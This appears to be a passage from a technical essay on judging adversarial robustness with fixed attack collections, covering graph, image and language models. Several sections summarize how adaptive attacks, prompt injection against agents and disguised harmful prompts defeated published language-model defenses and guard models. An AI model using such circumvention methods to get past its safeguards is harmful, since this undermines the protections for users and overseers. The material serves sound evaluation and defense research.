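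Two collections with the same budget could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model if FGA produced one and SGA the other. A direct attack that uses only one procedure has the same problem. If a defense passes a transfer test and then survives a direct attack with the same procedure, both tests may have missed the same weakness. Hou and colleagues' direct results have this limitation because they all come from PGD.

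### Stored prompts and language models

For language models, the fixed collection is usually a list of prompts that have worked as attacks on earlier models. The defense may be an input filter, additional training or extra instructions to the model. The defense's developers run the prompts on the defended model and report the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that still get the model to do what the attacker wants.

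*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses by attacking each one with methods adapted to it, including gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

This drop is far larger than the one Hou and colleagues found for graphs. One likely reason is the perturbation budget, which lets an attacker on a graph change only a fixed share of the links, whatever the defense. An attacker on a language model can usually rewrite the whole prompt, so a fixed collection of prompts covers a much smaller share of the possible attacks.

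The two success rates can also measure different things. A test on a stored list typically measures the average success rate of single attempts, while an adaptive attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a defense can still look nearly perfect on a list and fail against a persistent attacker, even when both measurements are correct. A fair comparison would report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

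The low attack success rates in the original papers are therefore compatible with the high ones that Nasr and colleagues found. The inventors were wrong only if they treated the result on the fixed collection as an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Which defenses get attacked

These cases probably overstate how often a defense that passes will later break. Researchers choose which defenses to attack, and a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one. Suppose 100 defenses pass a screen and direct attacks would break 50 of them. If researchers publish 80% of the successful attacks and 20% of the unsuccessful ones, readers will see 40 broken defenses and 10 that survived, which is a failure rate of 80% instead of the true 50%.

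Inventors have the opposite incentive. If they attack their own defense and it breaks, they may repair or abandon it, and readers will never see the result. RUNG and ProGAP did well in published tests against attacks that their inventors ran and described as adaptive, but similar defenses may have failed such tests without the results being published. The two biases work in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

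This problem affects the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues less, because they chose their seven defenses before running any experiments. Hou and colleagues also reported both kinds of result for each model in the table above, whether or not it did well on the transferred attack. But five of their eight defenses came from the earlier study, which had already shown that most of them were weak. The average loss of two thirds of the lead is therefore a poor forecast for a new defense built on a different idea.

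The attacks also varied in effort. Hou and colleagues ran one procedure on many models, while Mujkanovic and colleagues spent days on some individual defenses. None of these studies started with a list of defenses that had passed the unit test and attacked each with similar effort.

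## How to measure whether a screen is informative

A pass on a fixed collection is informative only if weak models pass less often than robust ones. No one has yet attacked many defenses that passed a fixed collection, using similar effort on each, so testers have to judge how informative a pass is by examining the collection itself. Six checks either measure the difference in pass rates or look for reasons it may have disappeared.

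### Known-broken models should fail

The most direct check uses models whose robustness is already known:

1. List defenses that adaptive attacks have broken, leaving out any whose perturbations are in the collection.
2. Add models that have withstood adaptive attacks, such as adversarially trained image networks.
3. Decide what counts as failing before running anything, for example "no more accurate than the GCN at a 5% budget".
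4. Run the collection on every model. The catch rate is the share of broken models that fail, and the false-alarm rate is the share of robust models that fail.

A screen is uninformative if its catch rate is close to its false-alarm rate, meaning that it fails broken models about as often as robust ones. For example, a screen that fails every model is useless, even though it catches all the broken ones.

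The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke give a rough empirical estimate of a screen's catch rate. Perturbations made without knowledge of the detector would have exposed six of them, or 60%, but with only ten detectors the 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%.

### What a pass is worth

In this invented example, a screen catches 14 of 20 known-broken defenses, or 70%, and raises no false alarms. If 10% of new defenses are robust before any screening, then 100 out of 1,000 are robust, and all 100 pass. The screen catches 630 of the other 900 and misses 270. So 370 defenses pass, and 100 of them, or 27%, are robust.

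In general, if $p$ is the prior chance that a defense is robust and $c$ is the catch rate, then with no false alarms

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

With 20 models, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 48% to 85%. The table shows what this does to the answer.

| Catch rate | Broken defenses that pass, out of 900 | Chance that a passing defense is robust |
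|---|---|---|
| 48% | 468 | 18% |
| 70% | 270 | 27% |
| 85% | 135 | 43% |
| 95% | 45 | 69% |

Raising the catch rate from 85% to 95% makes the biggest difference because it cuts the number of broken defenses that pass the screen by two thirds. Even then, almost a third of the defenses that pass are broken.

The tester also has to estimate the false-alarm rate, usually from very few models. If five robust models all pass, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. At that rate, with a 70% catch rate and a 10% prior chance that the model is robust, the chance of robustness would be 17% after a pass and about 7% after a failure. The prior also affects the result. With a 30% prior, the same catch rate and no false alarms, the chance of robustness after a pass would be 59%.

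A bigger problem is that the 20 known-broken defenses may not resemble the new one. A defense gets on the list only after someone has attacked it successfully, so the list probably contains too many that were easy to attack. Most are also older than the collection, so nobody designed them to resist it.

The 20 defenses may also belong to a few families. Suppose that 14 of them filter links by comparing words, and the screen catches 13. The other six work on the structure of the network, and the screen catches one. The overall catch rate is still 14 out of 20, but a new word filter that passes has a 61% chance of being robust, while a new structural defense that passes has only a 12% chance, hardly more than before the test. The tester should therefore report the catch rate for each family, even though the numbers are small.

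### Leaving out a defense's own perturbations

A collection usually does well against the models that its makers attacked to build it. To estimate how it would do against a new one, the tester can pretend that one of those models is new:

1. Choose a defense and remove the perturbations made for it.
2. Remove those made for its relatives. These include defenses that work on the same principle, and attacks that began from a perturbation found for the chosen defense.
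3. Run the defense on the rest and see how much of the damage remains.

If the defense has accuracy $c$ on clean data, $a_{\text{all}}$ on the worst input in the full collection and $a_{\text{rest}}$ on the worst remaining one, the share of the damage that remains is

$$R = \frac{c - a_{\text{rest}}}{c - a_{\text{all}}}.$$

For example, a defense's accuracy might fall from 80% to 50% on the full collection but only to 74% without its own graphs, so $R$ is 6/30, or 0.2. If several defenses have values this low, the collection works mainly because it contains an attack made for each of them, and it cannot contain one for a defense that doesn't exist yet. The known example among graph defenses is SVD-GCN, whose filter removes most changes planned for other models.

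Mujkanovic and colleagues ran each model's strongest graphs on all eight models, so their results already allow a simple version of this check. For each model, a reader can ignore the result for its own graphs and take the lowest of the other seven results. Excluding related graphs as well is harder, because several of the attacks started from perturbations found for other models. With only eight sources, few graphs may be left.

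Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, apply a version of the check to language models. Their collection, b3, tests models running as agents, which carry out tasks using tools. In an online game, 947 people attacked ten imaginary applications, each running on one of seven models. Of their 194,331 different attacks, 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues reran the successful ones on all seven models, kept 210 with high average scores, and used them to rank 34 models.

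They then recalculated the ranking, scoring each model only on attacks that players had written for other models, and the ranking did not change. This is reassuring, but the results of all seven models had already influenced which 210 attacks went into the collection. A stricter check would repeat the selection for each model without that model's results.

### Agreement with adaptive attacks

If enough models have results from both the collection and adaptive attacks, the tester can compare the two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

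$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Hou and colleagues tested eight graph defenses against both transferred and direct attacks, so their results make a good test case. If we rank the defenses by their lead over the GCN at a 10% budget under each kind of attack, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.76. This is just high enough to be statistically significant with eight models.

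However, most of the agreement comes from RUNG, TWIRLS and SoftMedian, three related defenses that took the top three places in both rankings. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.10, so the transferred attack gave almost no information about their order. A tester should therefore also calculate the correlation within families and among the best models, where people are most likely to use the ranking.

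A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are right. It compares only the order of the scores, so it ignores how much of their lead Hou and colleagues' defenses lost under direct attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar problem for image classifiers. Two measures of adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.64, but average robustness was 0.20 under the weaker measure and 0.04 under the stronger one, AutoAttack. Nearly all the models had almost no robustness under AutoAttack, so much of the ranking reflected small differences between them. *RobustBlack* also found that the rankings roughly agreed while the scores differed greatly.

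A correlation near zero, or one that disappears within families, is a bad result. It is also a bad sign if the models that do best on the collection do badly under adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model agent will read. Defenses with some of the lowest attack success rates on a fixed list of injections had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks.

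However, the two rates in that comparison come from different sets of cases. The fixed list covered 420 cases, while the more resource-intensive adaptive attacks covered 40 chosen because they were vulnerable. The 50% therefore probably overstates the rate across all 420. Running both kinds of attack on the same cases would avoid the problem.

Bazinska and colleagues tested whether their ranking was stable, which is separate from whether it agrees with adaptive attacks. They used a language model to adapt the attacks to ten new applications, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. When they adapted the attacks back to the original applications, the correlation was 0.57. They report that about 97% and 90% of random rankings, respectively, would have lower correlations. With 34 models, almost no random ranking would reach 0.57, so the percentages suggest that this comparison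 covered only about seven models.

### Information beyond clean accuracy and random changes

Models that are better at ordinary classification also tend to do better on perturbed inputs. If clean accuracy alone predicts how a model will do under adaptive attack, running the collection adds nothing. The tester needs results for many models and can proceed as follows:

1. Predict each model's accuracy under adaptive attack from its clean accuracy.
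2. Add its accuracy under random changes of the same size as the stored ones.
3. Add its score on the collection, and see whether predictions improve for models not used to fit them.

If the last step brings no improvement, the collection has failed the check.

With only one other measure to account for, the partial correlation is a quick substitute. Let $r_{SA}$ be the correlation between the screen and adaptive results, $r_{SC}$ between the screen and clean accuracy, and $r_{AC}$ between adaptive results and clean accuracy. The correlation that remains once clean accuracy is accounted for is

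$$\frac{r_{SA} - r_{SC}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SC}^2)(1 - r_{AC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the correlation between screen and adaptive results, $r_{SA}$, is 0.8, and their correlations with the variable being controlled for are 0.9 and 0.8. The screen seems to predict adaptive results well, but the partial correlation is only 0.31. If $r_{SA}$ were 0.72, the partial correlation would be zero.

This check matters for graphs because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defenses with higher clean accuracy also had a higher RAUC. Part of that correlation arises because higher clean accuracy itself raises the RAUC. A fairer comparison would use the accuracy each model loses at a fixed budget.

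Comparing the stored perturbations with random changes of the same size shows whether the choice of perturbations matters or only their size. ImageNet-Patch passed this part of the check only narrowly when compared with random patches. On a graph, the tester can randomly add and delete as many links as the attacker changed. If models lose about as much accuracy on these randomly changed graphs as on the stored ones, the collection measures tolerance of noise.

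A security test for language models may likewise measure only general ability. Bazinska and colleagues found that more capable models were usually more secure, but the two most capable models in their test ranked 8th and 14th for security. The collection therefore measures something besides capability, although we can't tell from these two exceptions whether it is resistance to attacks in general or only to the 210 in the collection.

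### Whether scores have saturated

A collection can become less informative as new models arrive. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score too similarly to tell apart and are close to the highest score anyone has achieved. They measure this by comparing the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right),$$

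where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is 1 if the five models are tied and close to 0 if they are clearly separated. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high. Benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated.

The index depends heavily on how you calculate the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the five best graph defenses score between 70% and 72% on 2,000 test papers. Using the square root, about 45, gives a standard error of 9.6 points and an index of 0.96, which is very high. Using all 2,000 gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an index of 0.14, which is low.

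In their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, after this switch, though their order hardly changed. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging a single one. To judge one collection, a tester could estimate the standard error from repeated runs on different splits of the data.

The share of new defenses that pass a screen is more useful than small differences between the top scores. In the invented example, 37% of new defenses should pass. If 95% start to pass while 10% are still robust, the catch rate must have fallen to about 6%, and a pass would raise the chance that a defense is robust only from 10% to 10.5%. The pass rate could also rise because defenses have improved, which the tester can check by designing attacks for a few that passed.

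*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a saturated benchmark can still be useful as a coarse filter after it stops being useful for ranking. The same is true of a screen as long as some new models fail it. The old perturbations are also worth keeping to catch a defense that repeats an old mistake.

### Whether the collection has leaked

Anyone can download a public collection, so a model may have been trained on it, or the model's inventors may have used it to choose settings. Either can happen unintentionally. If the inventors try 20 equally good settings, and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will typically be about 1.9 points too high.

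ImageNet-C is a fixed collection of photographs with ordinary distortions, such as blur and noise, which nobody designed to fool a model. Mintun (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that models did better on ImageNet-C when they had trained on similar-looking distortions. Several recent training methods helped much less against distortions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C.

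Later models didn't need special training to become familiar with it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, looked for the distortions in LAION, a huge set of images from the web on which many vision models have trained. They used three methods that would also suit a collection of adversarial images:

- They searched LAION for the names of the distortions and easily found similar images.
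- They compared the average features of the image sets. By a standard distance measure, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, and their own set of unusual distortions was about 70 from it.
- They compared scores. Models had reached a plateau on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on the new distortions.

Comparing scores provides the weakest evidence, because a plateau could also mean that the models had become robust to blur and noise.

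The most direct check is to make new perturbations with the same procedure and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A much better score on the published set is a bad result. Young (2025) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, testing ten guard models, which screen requests before a language model receives them. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones.

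Leakage is only one possible explanation for this gap. Many of the new prompts disguise a harmful request as business or research, so they may be harder. The public figure also seems to include 600 harmless prompts, which a guard gets right by not flagging them, while only ten of the new prompts are harmless. A cleaner comparison would use new prompts of the same kinds and in the same proportions. However, another guard, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points, so the change of prompts doesn't affect every model equally.

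Keeping part of a collection secret makes leakage less likely, but it can leave outsiders with a much weaker test. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their strongest attacks, partly so that developers couldn't tune their models to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the withheld attacks score 0.56 on average and the public ones 0.18. Secrecy also may not stop scores from bunching together. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 they studied were private.

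Tests on graphs can leak test data in their own way. In an evasion test on a citation network, the model usually trains on the clean graph, which already contains the test papers and their true links. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can then achieve perfect robustness trivially, by storing the clean graph during training and using it in place of whatever graph the attacker supplies. Its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy, although it has learned nothing about resisting attacks.

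They found a milder version of this in earlier work on adversarial training for graphs. Those models first predicted topics for the unlabeled papers in the clean graph and then trained on the predictions, so information about the clean test papers leaked into the final model. This step accounted for most of the reported gain in robustness. A more flexible network trained the same way kept almost constant accuracy on Cora under severe attack because it had memorized which topic went with which words. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) says that many supposedly robust graph networks exploit this flaw.

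The evasion half of Mujkanovic and colleagues' unit test has the same weakness. To check for memorization, a tester can give the trained model a graph in which every link is random. Such links contain no information about topics, so a model that still clearly beats a well-tuned MLP is probably relying on the links it remembers. Gosch and colleagues address this by removing the test papers from the graph during training. The stored graphs may be weaker against a model trained this way, because their makers designed them to attack models that had seen every paper.

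### Tests with planted answers

For most models, nobody knows whether a harmful perturbation exists when an attack finds none. Some researchers get around this by building a model in which they know that one exists. Zimmermann and colleagues do this separately for each image:

1. Draw 999 random points around the image, well inside the budget, and one point at a corner of the permitted range.
2. Keep the network as it is, except for its last layer.
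3. Train a new last layer to separate the corner point from the image and the 999 others. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. The corner point is within the budget and changes the answer, so a good attack should find it or another point like it.

The attack must succeed on at least 95% of the images. The test is also run with random guessing, since a test that guessing can pass is too easy. Defenses that detect and reject perturbed images need an additional, reversed test, in which the attack must find a perturbation that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail this reversed test, even though it can pass the ordinary one.

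One of the eleven original attacks that failed found a perturbation for only 4% of the images because a mistake in the code let some layers of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time on the modified network. It also lowered the real defense's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

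Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the modified network the two labels are always the same, so the test couldn't reveal the error. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defenses, so stronger attacks on those defenses may exist.

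In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) test verifiers, the programs that compute certificates, on networks with planted counterexamples. A verifier with a bug may certify a model that isn't robust, and this is hard to notice if no attack can find a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained 26 small networks to give the wrong answer at chosen points and resist attack everywhere else. They kept a planted counterexample only if neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found any counterexample around the same input. This left 206 of the 260 they had planted.

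Most of the verifiers' answers were sound, but three of the four programs wrongly certified some of these cases. The benchmark is now part of an annual competition for verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that year's version had a counterexample, so a program could have avoided errors by never certifying anything. Zhou and colleagues' full collection also contains cases with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume the answer. The next year's competition kept the benchmark and added a second kind of network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

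The hidden counterexamples also show that even very strong attacks can find nothing around an input where the model is not robust. In the two networks Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the counterexamples lay within about 0.001 of a point the network classified correctly, while the budgets were 0.2 and 0.5. Such narrow gaps may be rare in ordinary networks, because these networks were specially trained to create them.

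Both kinds of test use fixed problems with known answers, as a stored collection does, but they examine the attack or the verifier, not the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also tests attacks, ranking different implementations by how close they come to the best possible result.

Treated as an attack, a fixed collection would almost certainly fail Zimmermann and colleagues' test. Its perturbations were made before the network was modified, so one of them would land in the planted region only by luck. By the test's standard, a pass on the collection alone cannot support a claim of robustness.

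### What to report

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that differences in prompts, attacks, models and scoring make published success rates for attacks on language models hard to compare. The same is true of screens. A report of a screen result should state:

- which collection and version the tester used, which parts they left out, and which models supplied the perturbations;
- whether the test was evasion or poisoning, and which splits and random seeds the tester used;
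- the lowest accuracy at each budget with its uncertainty, next to the results for a tuned GCN and an MLP, or for an undefended network if the inputs are images;
- accuracy on clean inputs and under random changes of equal size;
- how many of the stored changes remained after the defense had cleaned the input;
- whether anyone used the collection, or similar perturbations, for training or for choosing settings;
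- the catch rate on known-broken defenses, particularly those similar to the new one;
- which adaptive attacks the inventors tried, and what happened.

A screen is more informative when it uses several perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a failed attack can look like real robustness when a model is evaluated at only one fixed budget. If accuracy hardly falls even when the attacker is allowed to change a large share of the links, the perturbations probably aren't reaching the model.

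A hypothetical report for a graph defense might read: "The model's lowest accuracy across all the stored poisoning graphs at a 5% budget, averaged over ten seeds, was 71%, give or take one point, compared with 68% for the tuned GCN. The defense deleted 80% of the attackers' added links before training. Its developers chose its settings without using the collection. Testing on the collection exposes three of seven similar defenses that are known to be broken, and nobody has yet designed an attack specifically for this defense."
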